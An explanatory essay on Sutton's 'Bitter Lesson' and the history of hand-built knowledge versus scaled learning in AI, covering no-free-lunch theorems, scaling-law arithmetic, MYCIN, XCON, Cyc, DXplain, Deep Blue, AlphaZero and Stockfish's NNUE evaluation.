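# Human Knowledge and Scaled Learning in the History of AI, and What the Record Implies for Alignment

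## The claim that scaled learning beats built-in human knowledge

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) can make a machine good at a task by building in what people know about it, or by giving the machine a general procedure for finding solutions and a lot of calculation to run it with. Most successful systems have mixed the two, in proportions that changed over the decades. A *human-designed prior* is anything about a domain that people put into a system before it learns or searches, such as a rule, a measurement that an expert chose, the layout of a neural network, or an assumed symmetry. A *general method* works across domains and improves with more *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system.

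Rich Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, is a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the best-known case that general methods eventually outperform those that rely on built-in human knowledge, and by a large margin. The claim matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because many alignment methods depend on values or structure that people specify, and these methods may also be outperformed if built-in knowledge loses everywhere else.

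### Sutton's argument

Sutton draws the lesson from four observations about 70 years of research. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems, which always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress. The breakthrough then comes from the opposing approach of scaling up computation through search (trying many possibilities) and learning (adjusting a system to data or experience). His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He calls the lesson bitter because each success came at the expense of an approach that researchers preferred.

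Sutton's explanation is economic. Researchers who treat compute as fixed can do little except add knowledge, but the price of compute falls exponentially, so far more becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. The price has kept falling since he wrote. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks the industry, finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years; its underlying data give a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Compute for training the leading language models has grown much faster, fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Cheaper chips account for a factor of about 1.5 in that yearly growth, and most of the rest must come from developers spending more. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen observes in his notes on Sutton's essay that willingness to pay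 is not strictly part of an argument about unit cost, though it also makes more compute available. Growth in spending may end sooner than the fall in prices, because budgets are limited.

Sutton writes that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they tend to. He gives three reasons: time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, people become attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to use more computation. Only the last reason can be tested by experiments on the systems themselves. None of the three would apply to a prior that takes little labour to build and leaves the method simple.

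His closing advice goes further than the history. He argues that the contents of minds are too complex for simple schemes of space, objects, other agents or symmetries, so researchers should stop building such schemes into machines and build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture the complexity. He wants systems that can discover as people do, not systems that contain what people have already discovered. But his paragraph on computer vision fits poorly with this advice, because it says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariances. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. People who use it are therefore building in a symmetry, the assumption that a cat on the left is the same thing as a cat on the right.

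### Four ways for human knowledge to enter a system

How much the advice rules out depends on what counts as building knowledge in. The makers of a spam filter, for example, can write rules, such as one that blocks any message about a lottery prize. They can choose *features*, quantities that a hand-written formula computes from the raw input (such as the share of capital letters), and let a learning program weigh them. Or they can design the network to treat a phrase the same way wherever it occurs. They can supply human examples, such as messages that users have marked as spam. They must also set an objective, which might count blocking a genuine message as ten times worse than letting spam through. In mathematics and programming, the objective is often a *verifier*, a program that checks whether an answer is correct but contains no method for finding one.

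Sutton clearly attacks rules and hand-made features. In his account of speech recognition, the losing methods relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Early vision researchers, he says, relied on edges, cylinder-like solids and SIFT features, a hand-designed description of distinctive points in an image. He is ambivalent about network structure, as convolution shows. It is harder to tell whether his argument also covers human examples. He credits deep learning's success in speech partly to huge training sets, which people made. But a large body of human writing contains much of what people have discovered, which is exactly what he did not want the machine to contain. He has since doubted that language models follow his lesson at all.

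Sutton does not discuss the objective as a form of human knowledge. A Go program that learns by *self-play* (playing against copies of itself) still needs the rules of Go to determine who won, and people wrote those rules. Few people would count this against the bitter lesson, because the rules define the goal without specifying how to reach it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes a related distinction between knowing about a domain and concentrating on it. As scale increases, engineers need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system still benefits from working on proteins specifically.

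On this reading, Sutton's claim is about how a system achieves its goals. Much of what alignment researchers want to specify concerns the goals themselves, which they convey through examples and objectives. Sutton's position is least clear on human input of that kind.

### Why every learner needs some bias

The advice to build in only methods of discovery, taken to the extreme, would call for a learner with no assumptions, which cannot work. Infinitely many rules fit the numbers 2, 4 and 6, so a program that continues with 8 has favoured one of them for some reason other than the data. An *inductive bias* is a preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In a survey of the subject, Gordon and desJardins distinguish representational bias, which limits the solutions a learner can express, from procedural bias, which governs the order in which the learner considers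 them.

David Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the point a mathematical form, now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. It states that all learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside their training data when averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counted equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of a program that guesses on each of three mornings whether oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results from earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible programs. One program always guesses "tasty", another predicts that yesterday's result will repeat, and another predicts that it will reverse. Every program guesses perfectly in exactly one history, makes one mistake in three, makes two mistakes in another three, and is wrong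 every time in the remaining one. Each program's average error rate is therefore one half, the same as random guessing.

Cross-validation chooses the algorithm that does best on data held back from training, while Wolpert's "anti-cross-validation" chooses the one that does worst. The result implies that even these two methods perform equally well on average over all problems.

The argument's weak point is that it counts all histories equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that treating all histories as equally likely assumes that learning is impossible, since the past then carries no information about the future. They accept the narrower lesson that any procedure that draws conclusions from data alone must have an inductive bias. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), similarly holds that scientists' trust in cross-validation must correspond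 to some assumption about which problems tend to arise in the world.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that one broad preference for simplicity can serve many domains. This supports Sutton, whose claim would be weaker if each domain needed its own bias. Real data are compressible, meaning that a program much shorter than the data can reproduce them. Random data almost never are. At most one in 512 random bit strings has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Neural networks favour compressible patterns. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables about advertising clicks and airline delays into images, gave them to networks designed for photographs, and could prove useful limits on the networks' error, although the tables had no spatial structure. Even language models with random, untrained weights favoured the simpler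 continuations of number sequences.

A bias that helps on many kinds of data need not be the best one for any of them. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) improved small language models on all seven datasets they tried by tuning only 128 numbers in the models' design to each kind of data. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore cannot settle the dispute. It is still unclear how specific a bias should be, and whether a specific one stays useful as compute grows.

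### Three effects on the curve of error against compute

Scaling laws put that in measurable form. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, use a standard one, here slightly simplified:

L = E + A × C^(−γ)

L is the loss, a measure of a model's error, and C is compute. E is the *error floor*, the loss that remains however much compute or data the system gets. A sets the height of the curve above the floor, and the exponent γ sets how steeply the curve falls. Priors can change E, A, or γ.

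Building a false assumption into a model raises the lowest error it can reach. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) derives a lower bound on the error that a wrong symmetry causes, with handwritten digits as an example. Suppose a network is designed to give the same answer when an image is turned upside down. This is harmless for a 0. An upside-down 4 is not a digit, so no example contradicts the assumption. But a 6 becomes a 9. If all ten digits are equally common and an upside-down 6 looks just like a 9, the network must misclassify at least half of the sixes and nines, so its overall error rate is at least 10% however it is trained.

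Other design choices reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance by a fixed factor. The factor by which a choice reduces compute is called its *compute multiplier*. When Chen and colleagues made a standard transformer, the network behind today's language models, deeper relative to its width, the multiplier stayed near 1.08 at every budget. When they instead added layers partway through training and changed how signals pass between blocks of layers, it rose from 1.30 at 10^18 arithmetic operations to 1.55 at 10^20. A rising multiplier means that the slope has changed.

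An invented example shows how much these effects differ in size. A hand-built system has a 15% error rate, which more compute does not reduce. A general learner has an error rate of 60% × C^(−0.15), where C is compute in multiples of its smallest training run, and this rate has no floor. The learner starts with four times the error rate of the hand-built system, so to match it, the learner needs C^0.15 = 4. That gives C = 4^(1/0.15), or about 10,300, which is 13.3 doublings of compute. This is the *crossover*, the amount of compute at which the general method overtakes. Suppose the learner is given a prior that multiplies its effective compute by 1.55, the figure from Chen and colleagues, held constant here although theirs was still growing. Since 1.55 is 2 to the power 0.63, the prior reduces the compute needed by 0.63 of a doubling. A prior that instead raised the exponent from 0.15 to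 0.20 would reduce it by 3.3 doublings at the crossover and by 5 at an error rate of 7.5%.

| Invented system | Doublings of compute to reach 15% error | Doublings to reach 7.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built, fixed at 15% | 0 | never |
| General learner, exponent 0.15 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Same learner, compute multiplied by 1.55 | 12.7 | 19.4 |
| Same learner, exponent raised to 0.20 | 10 | 15 |

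Achieving 13.3 doublings takes about 23 years at the rate chips have become cheaper, and under six years at the rate the largest training runs have grown. The multiplier of 1.55 equals roughly 13 months of growth at the first rate and three months at the second.

Scaling alone never overtakes a prior whose only effect is to multiply compute by a constant. Such a prior saves the same 0.63 of a doubling at every budget, so a developer should drop it only if the labour or complication it adds outweighs that saving. Built-in knowledge can plateau and then lose to scaled learning, as Sutton describes, only if it puts a floor under the error or flattens the slope of the scaling curve.

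Researchers disagree about whether design can change slopes at all. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) hypothesize that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, so that loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^(−1/6) and changes in architecture or data alter only the coefficients. Halving that part of the loss would then always take 64 times the compute. Their hypothesis agrees well with published results from several model families. Chen and colleagues report rising multipliers, which count against it, and their fitted curve closely predicted the result of a run with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. But the fit spans only a hundredfold range of compute, and their projected multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 operations lies far outside that range. Their changes also improve a general method without encoding anything about language,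 so Sutton has no reason to oppose them.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports a result about domain knowledge that is harder to reconcile with the claim. In networks trained to predict the forces between atoms, error fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.142 for a network with no built-in rotational symmetry and 0.403 for the one with the richest treatment of it. Halving the error therefore takes about 130 times the compute without the symmetry and less than six times with it. Adding the symmetry as a penalty in the training objective, rather than building it into the network, did not improve the exponent, and each training example took six times as much compute to process.

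Games have no natural error rate, so researchers usually plot *Elo* ratings against compute. If one player's rating exceeds another's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, or 76 points from 100 games. On an Elo chart a plateau appears as a rating that stops rising.

### What would count as evidence

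Sutton's claim is hard to refute as he states it. Nielsen objects that "ultimately" gives no time frame, so a hybrid of knowledge and computation could remain the best choice for the next decade without contradicting the essay. He also suspects that Sutton's examples are skewed in favour of the claim. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, criticises both camps for arguing mostly by assertion and isolated demonstration. Past victories by systems with less built-in knowledge are weak evidence, because those systems often also had newer hardware and more data.

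Better evidence would come from running both approaches over a wide range of budgets and tuning each one separately. Tuning can decide the result. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified networks with the settings that suited the standard one, the modified network lost its advantage in slope. The claim gains support if the hand-built system levels off, the general one overtakes it, and an *ablation* (removing one component and measuring the change) shows that the priors left in the winner matter less as compute grows. It loses support if a prior's multiplier rises with compute, if the winner fails without its priors, or if the knowledge has only moved from the rules into the examples or the objective. A flat multiplier falls in between, because the prior remains useful but most of the improvement still comes from computation.

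A prior can also help simply by constraining the learner, because any constraint, true or false, leaves fewer ways to go wrong. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) controls for this by comparing a network that has the correct symmetry with one that has an equally large but incorrect symmetry. Both networks are equally constrained, so any advantage of the first must come from the knowledge built into it.

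Whether built-in knowledge helps can depend on whether data or compute is scarce. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues trained networks with and without built-in symmetry to predict how rigid bodies interact. When data was limited, the networks without built-in symmetry could catch up if they also trained on transformed copies of the examples and made enough passes over them. But the symmetric networks performed better at every compute budget tested.

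## Expert systems and Cyc

An *expert system* is a program that applies rules from human specialists to a problem in their field, such as choosing a drug for an infection. Almost all of its skill comes from human-designed priors. Sutton does not mention expert systems in his essay, although they are the purest case of what he argues against. A faster computer does little for them, because it produces the same advice sooner. To improve the advice, people have to write more or better rules.

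### How a MYCIN rule works

A team at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It found the rules that could establish the goal, then checked each rule's conditions by applying further rules or asking the doctor.

*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) discusses a rule that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and aerobic, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. An expert gave this rule a *certainty factor* of 0.8, on a scale from −1 (disproved) to 1 (certain). A rule's certainty factor expresses how far its conditions, if true, should shift belief in its conclusion.

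The conditions have certainty factors too. Suppose they are 1.0 for the stain, 0.8 for the shape and 0.6 for the aerobic growth. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

0.8 × min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

If any condition had scored 0.2 or less, MYCIN would have dropped the rule, which saved the doctor from answering questions about remote possibilities.

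Suppose another rule supports the same conclusion with a factor of 0.5. MYCIN combines two positive factors X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), which gives 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74. If a further rule counts against the conclusion with a factor of −0.4, MYCIN adds the two factors and divides by one minus the smaller of their absolute values, which gives (0.74 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.57.

The exact factors mattered little. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, describes a 1979 experiment in which two of them rounded the factors in all the rules and reran ten meningitis cases. When they allowed only the sizes 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only three, probably because one drug works against many organisms. Most of MYCIN's skill must therefore have come from the links that experts had drawn between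 findings and conclusions.

### MYCIN's trial against physicians

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult meningitis cases, chosen by a physician unfamiliar with its methods. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student worked from the same written summaries. They had to prescribe drugs before the cause of the infection was known. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

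| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (out of 80) | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters (out of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
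| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN came first, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, and the trial covered only ten cases. The raters also disagreed. In one case, four would have prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN did, and the other four rejected it. The trial supports the claim that MYCIN performed at a specialist's level on a narrow task when given a summary that a person had prepared.

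Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter by the developers, attributes this mostly to practical obstacles. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour, and doctors would have had to type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. Most doctors were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics. The two physicians who had supplied much of the knowledge were leaving, and money to extend it was hard to find. The team stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its advice out of date, though no general method had overtaken it.

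### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation did keep the rules of its expert system XCON, originally R1, up to date. Digital sold VAX computers to customers' specifications, and XCON turned each order into a complete set of components that would work together. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* recounts that Digital failed to write a conventional program for this, then brought in John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. His system started from the order and added to the configuration whenever a rule's conditions matched. It needed little search because the rules usually determined the next step. By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year.

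The savings depended on constant revision. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but its rules were becoming harder to change, so Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began to rewrite the system in it. XCON was limited by the labour needed to keep it accurate, not by an error floor, and faster computers did not reduce that labour.

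### Why adding rules became harder

*Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's developers, calls knowledge acquisition "the critical bottleneck in building expert systems". Much medical judgment is not written down, and experts find it easier to correct a program's mistake on a particular patient than to state a general rule. Engineers therefore had to draft rules, run cases, show the results to the expert and revise. The team built tools that let experts enter rules without an engineer, but expected them to be enough only in very simple domains. Experts in complex domains seemed to have less time to give. When experts used different concepts, the developers had no method for reconciling the differences, and the best solution they found was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of consistency.

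MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, which made the experts' task harder. Heckerman points out in *The Certainty-Factor Model* that doctors are more comfortable judging how likely a disease is to produce a symptom than how strongly a symptom indicates a disease.

Rules also interfered with one another. The developers had hoped that people could add or change each rule without touching the rest. This works for strict logic but often fails when conclusions are uncertain, as Heckerman shows with a burglar alarm. Suppose a system has the rule that a ringing alarm indicates a burglary, with a factor of 0.99. Neighbours phone to say the alarm is ringing, and the system rightly raises its estimate of a burglary. Then the radio reports an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm. The system treats the report as further evidence that the alarm rang, so the rule raises the estimate again.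 The estimate should fall instead, because the earthquake could explain the ringing.

An engineer could add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary. But then an earthquake report would lower the estimate even when nobody had heard an alarm. To get every case right, the engineer would need a rule for each combination of observations. Three yes-or-no observations have eight combinations, and ten have 1,024.

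Overlapping evidence causes a similar error. Three news reports with a factor of 0.5 each combine to 0.875, even if all three reporters copied the same source, in which case the combined factor should still be 0.5. MYCIN's developers wanted some overlap so that the program could still work if one test result was missing. Anyone who added a rule therefore had to check which existing rules counted the same evidence.

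*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reproduces messages from 1976 in which the team argued about this. Victor Yu, a physician writing the meningitis rules, gave weak clues certainty factors as low as 0.05 and relied on them to add up. Four clues at 0.05 combine to 0.19 and have no effect, but a fifth raises the total to 0.23, which is past the cut-off. Bill Clancey objected that clues could add up in combinations that made no medical sense. Yu replied that spelling out the sensible combinations would take far more rules. Jan Aikins, another member of the team, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without damaging the system. People who write rules for the behaviour of today's AI models also have to consider how the rules interact.

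Heckerman recommends belief networks, in which an expert specifies which facts directly influence which others, and probability theory determines the indirect effects. These networks handle the earthquake example correctly, but people still have to supply the structure, so the remedy was a better human-designed prior.

Even a large set of specialist rules leaves out what everyone knows. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it. The AI researcher Patrick Winston told Scientific American that an expert system that mistakenly recommended "a barrel of penicillin" would have no way to recognise that this was absurd.

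### Cyc

Douglas Lenat set out to supply the missing common sense. AM, the program he wrote for his doctorate, searched for interesting mathematical ideas using hand-written rules of thumb. Both AM and its successor, Eurisko, made promising discoveries at first and then ran out of new ones. Lenat concluded that a program needs a broad base of everyday knowledge to keep learning. In 1984 he began building such a knowledge base, called Cyc, at a research consortium in Texas.

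Lenat planned for people to enter millions of facts and rules by hand, after which Cyc would learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments, according to an essay by Yuxi Liu that Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*. He was betting that scaled learning would work only after people had built in a very large prior.

Cyc's staff wrote its knowledge in a formal language that extends predicate logic, the standard logic of objects and their relations. A statement about a category also applies to its members, so nobody has to record separately that each dog is an animal. Statements belong to contexts, so Cyc can record that Sherlock Holmes lived in London within the stories but never existed outside them. Cyc answers a question by chaining statements together, much as in a proof. General proof search over millions of statements is slow, so the developers also wrote specialised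 procedures for common kinds of question.

In an example from MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Cyc identified a possible case of insider dealing. It combined an organisational chart showing that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier with its general knowledge that people who sit together know each other. The company selling Cyc was then developing such applications with banks. Adding knowledge was still a bottleneck after three decades of work on common sense, because for each application the company's staff had to interview specialists and read the client's documents to supply what Cyc lacked.

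In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reports that 100 person-years had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, from which millions more statements were inferred. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. These figures imply about 10,000 axioms per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 rules per person-year after that. The later total may include some statements that Cyc inferred or imported, in which case the rate of hand-coding rose even less. If Cyc had begun to learn by itself on the scale Lenat expected, its knowledge should have grown much faster than the labor spent on it.

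Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that no evidence of general intelligence ever emerged. Liu also criticises Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the work, for secrecy and insularity. *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), a profile of Lenat, quotes the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos calling Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI".

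Cyc's defenders mostly defend its aim. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World with Logic*, wonders whether AM's rules of thumb about which theorems are interesting might still be worth pursuing. Neither shows that Cyc came close to its goal.

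Because Cycorp has been secretive and there were no public tests over the years, outsiders cannot tell whether Cyc's performance levelled off as its knowledge grew, which is the pattern Sutton describes. But Lenat's main prediction was wrong, because language models have since learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone first writing a million axioms for them.

### DXplain and the rules still in use

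Some of the old expert systems have lasted. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, has had the diagnostic system DXplain since 1984. In May 2025 its researchers published a comparison of DXplain with language models in *JAMA Network Open*. They gave DXplain, ChatGPT and Gemini 36 patient cases, with and without laboratory results, and checked whether each system listed the correct diagnosis. The percentages below come from *Traditional AI better at diagnosis* in Becker's Hospital Review, and the case counts are calculated from them.

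| System | Correct diagnosis listed, with laboratory data | Without laboratory data |
|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 72% (26 cases) | 56% (20 cases) |
| ChatGPT | 64% (23 cases) | 42% (15 cases) |
| Gemini | 58% (21 cases) | 39% (14 cases) |

DXplain beat ChatGPT by three cases with laboratory data and by five without, and in a sample of 36, differences of that size can easily arise by chance. The result shows that a hand-built system could still compete with the general models of the time, which newer ones have since replaced, but it doesn't show which approach improves faster. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI* suggests combining the two, with a language model extracting the findings from a doctor's notes and passing them to a system such as DXplain. That would remove some of the typing that made MYCIN impractical.

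The same hospital group published a newer study in April 2026. Its researchers tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases in 2025, presenting each case in stages, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. Medical students scored the answers against a reference manual. TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds* reports that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given full information. But more than 80% of the time they failed to give an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider while the evidence is incomplete. The scores compare the models with the manual, so they don't show how DXplain would have done on the same cases.

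Rules tend to last where the problem is narrow. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) contrasted the field's unrealistic expectations with actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. MYCIN's developers recommended their method for problems with a fixed list of possible answers and a limited vocabulary. Their next system, ONCOCIN, helped doctors follow experimental cancer treatments, and most of its rules came from the written treatment plans. It entered limited use at a Stanford clinic in 1981, where doctors spent five to seven minutes using it for each patient.

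Organisations still use rules to calculate taxes, decide who qualifies for a benefit, check product configurations and warn about dangerous drug combinations. Staff can inspect the rule behind a decision and change it the day a policy changes. In tax and benefits, the law defines the correct answer, so a programmer who encodes the law accurately is specifying the goal. A diagnostic rule, by contrast, is a guess about how diseases behave, and more data can show that it is wrong.

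## Chess programs

Chess allows a more exact test of Sutton's claim than medicine or common sense does. The rules define success, so developers can detect a difference of a few Elo points between two programs by having them play each other tens of thousands of times. Sutton's first example is the 1997 match in which IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

### How an engine chooses a move

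A chess engine has two main parts. Its *search* looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and its *evaluation* estimates how good the resulting positions are. For decades people wrote the evaluation by hand. They chose features of a position, gave each one a weight, and had the program add up the products:

value = weight 1 × feature 1 + weight 2 × feature 2 + …

In this invented example, White has lost a rook but has an extra bishop and an extra pawn.

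| Feature | White minus Black | Weight (in pawns) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooks | −1 | 5 | −5.0 |
| Bishops and knights | +1 | 3 | +3.0 |
| Pawns | +1 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Owning both bishops | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Available moves | +8 | 0.05 | +0.4 |
| Pawns sheltering the king | +2 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| Total | | | +0.5 |

White's pieces are worth one pawn less than Black's, but the program rates White's position better by half a pawn. If the programmer had set the weight for king shelter to zero, the total would be −0.1 and the program would rate Black's position better.

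The search combines many such numbers. Suppose White can play move A or move B. Black has two replies to A, which lead to positions worth +2.0 and −1.0 to White, and two replies to B, worth +0.5 and +0.8. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth −1.0 and B +0.5, and White plays B. If the program looks at B first, it can abandon A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1.0, because A can no longer be the better move. This shortcut, called *alpha-beta pruning*, never changes the answer and works in any game of this type. Hsu explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that it lets a program search about twice as deep if the program tries good moves first.

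Other parts of the search depend on knowledge of chess. A program that stops at a fixed depth may evaluate a position as a pawn ahead when it is about to lose its queen. *Quiescence search* therefore continues past the limit while there are captures to consider. Hsu cites an early measurement in which quiescence search was worth as much as searching four plies deeper (a ply is one move by one player). It usually multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more plies can multiply that number by a thousand.

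### Deep Blue

Sutton attributes Deep Blue's victory to "massive, deep search" and describes the approach as simpler than the ones it beat. The search was massive. Deep Blue had 480 custom chips, and its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), report that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in the long searches of the 1997 match. It looked about 12 plies ahead in general and up to about 40 along forcing lines. Sutton is also right about the earlier history. Hsu recalls that the first chess programs tried to imitate human thinking, and that programs built for speed took over from the late 1970s.

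But Deep Blue's evaluation was complex, and the team worked hardest on it. An earlier version had lost to Kasparov in 1996. The match was tied after four games, but Kasparov then found the machine's weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone was not enough, and the team decided to put as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chip and treat speed as secondary. In its slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, the team set the goal of including every evaluation term found in chess books, along with new terms for every known weakness of computer players. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* recounts that IBM hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin to test and develop this knowledge full-time.

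The evaluation grew from about 6,400 features to over 8,000, and Campbell, Hoane and Hsu write that they spent "the vast majority" of the time between the matches on it. One feature concerned rooks, which are usually worth more on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in their way. Deep Blue also gave a rook about half of that bonus if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn, since the file might soon open. Nielsen quotes the designers calling this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match.

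Hsu estimates that further software work would have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent that effort on chess knowledge, evidently thinking it would help more than another doubling of speed. With enough money, the team could also have built a machine more than a hundred times faster by adding processors.

The match cannot show whether they were right, because the 1997 machine was about twice as fast as its predecessor and also contained more chess knowledge, and six games are too few to separate the two effects. Deep Blue supports Sutton's claim that large-scale search was necessary to beat the champion, but not the claim that search made human knowledge unnecessary. Nielsen calls the machine a hybrid and guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a program trying to learn chess from scratch in 1997 would have lost badly to it.

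### AlphaZero

Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero did learn chess from scratch, through self-play, using a method developed for Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a position and estimates the likely result and which moves are worth considering. Training took nine hours, during which 5,000 specialised chips generated 44 million games.

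AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a leading engine with a hand-written evaluation. It won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo. It examined 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million. The match showed that a machine could learn a better evaluation than experts had written over decades, but not which program made better use of equal compute, because AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors.

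People still supplied AlphaZero with the rules, a network layout that matched the board's grid, the typical number of legal moves and a maximum game length. None of this specified what makes a position good.

### Stockfish learns its evaluation

After AlphaZero's win, Stockfish's developers kept their program's search but replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network. They announced the change in August 2020. The network was of a type called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", which developers of shogi (Japanese chess) programs had invented in 2018. In 60,000 fast games, Stockfish with the network beat Stockfish with the hand-written evaluation by 93 Elo. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the program played better even though it searched only about half as many positions per second.

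Silver and colleagues had noted that earlier engines combining neural networks with alpha-beta search could not compete with hand-written evaluations, because the networks were too slow. NNUE solves this with an unusual input. Each player's half of the network has a separate input for every combination of the king's square, the kind of another piece, and that piece's square. There are ten kinds of piece besides the kings, counting both colours, and each king square also has one spare input, so each half has 64 × (10 × 64 + 1) = 41,024 inputs. At most 30 of them are on at once, because there are at most 30 pieces besides the kings.

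The first layer turns these inputs into 256 numbers per player by adding up a list of 256 weights for each piece on the board. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the list for a knight on g1 and adds the list for a knight on f3. This takes 512 additions and subtractions, while recalculating from scratch with 30 pieces would take 7,680. The program recalculates a player's numbers from scratch only when that player's king moves. The later layers are tiny, and the network uses small whole numbers, which an ordinary processor can handle many at a time. A graphics chip would not help, because sending each position to it would take longer than the calculation.

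The network learns from positions that a slower process has already evaluated. At first the developers used evaluations from Stockfish's own search, which still relied on the hand-written function. The network learned to predict, without searching, what the search had found by looking several moves ahead. A better evaluation improves the engine's search, which can then produce better training data.

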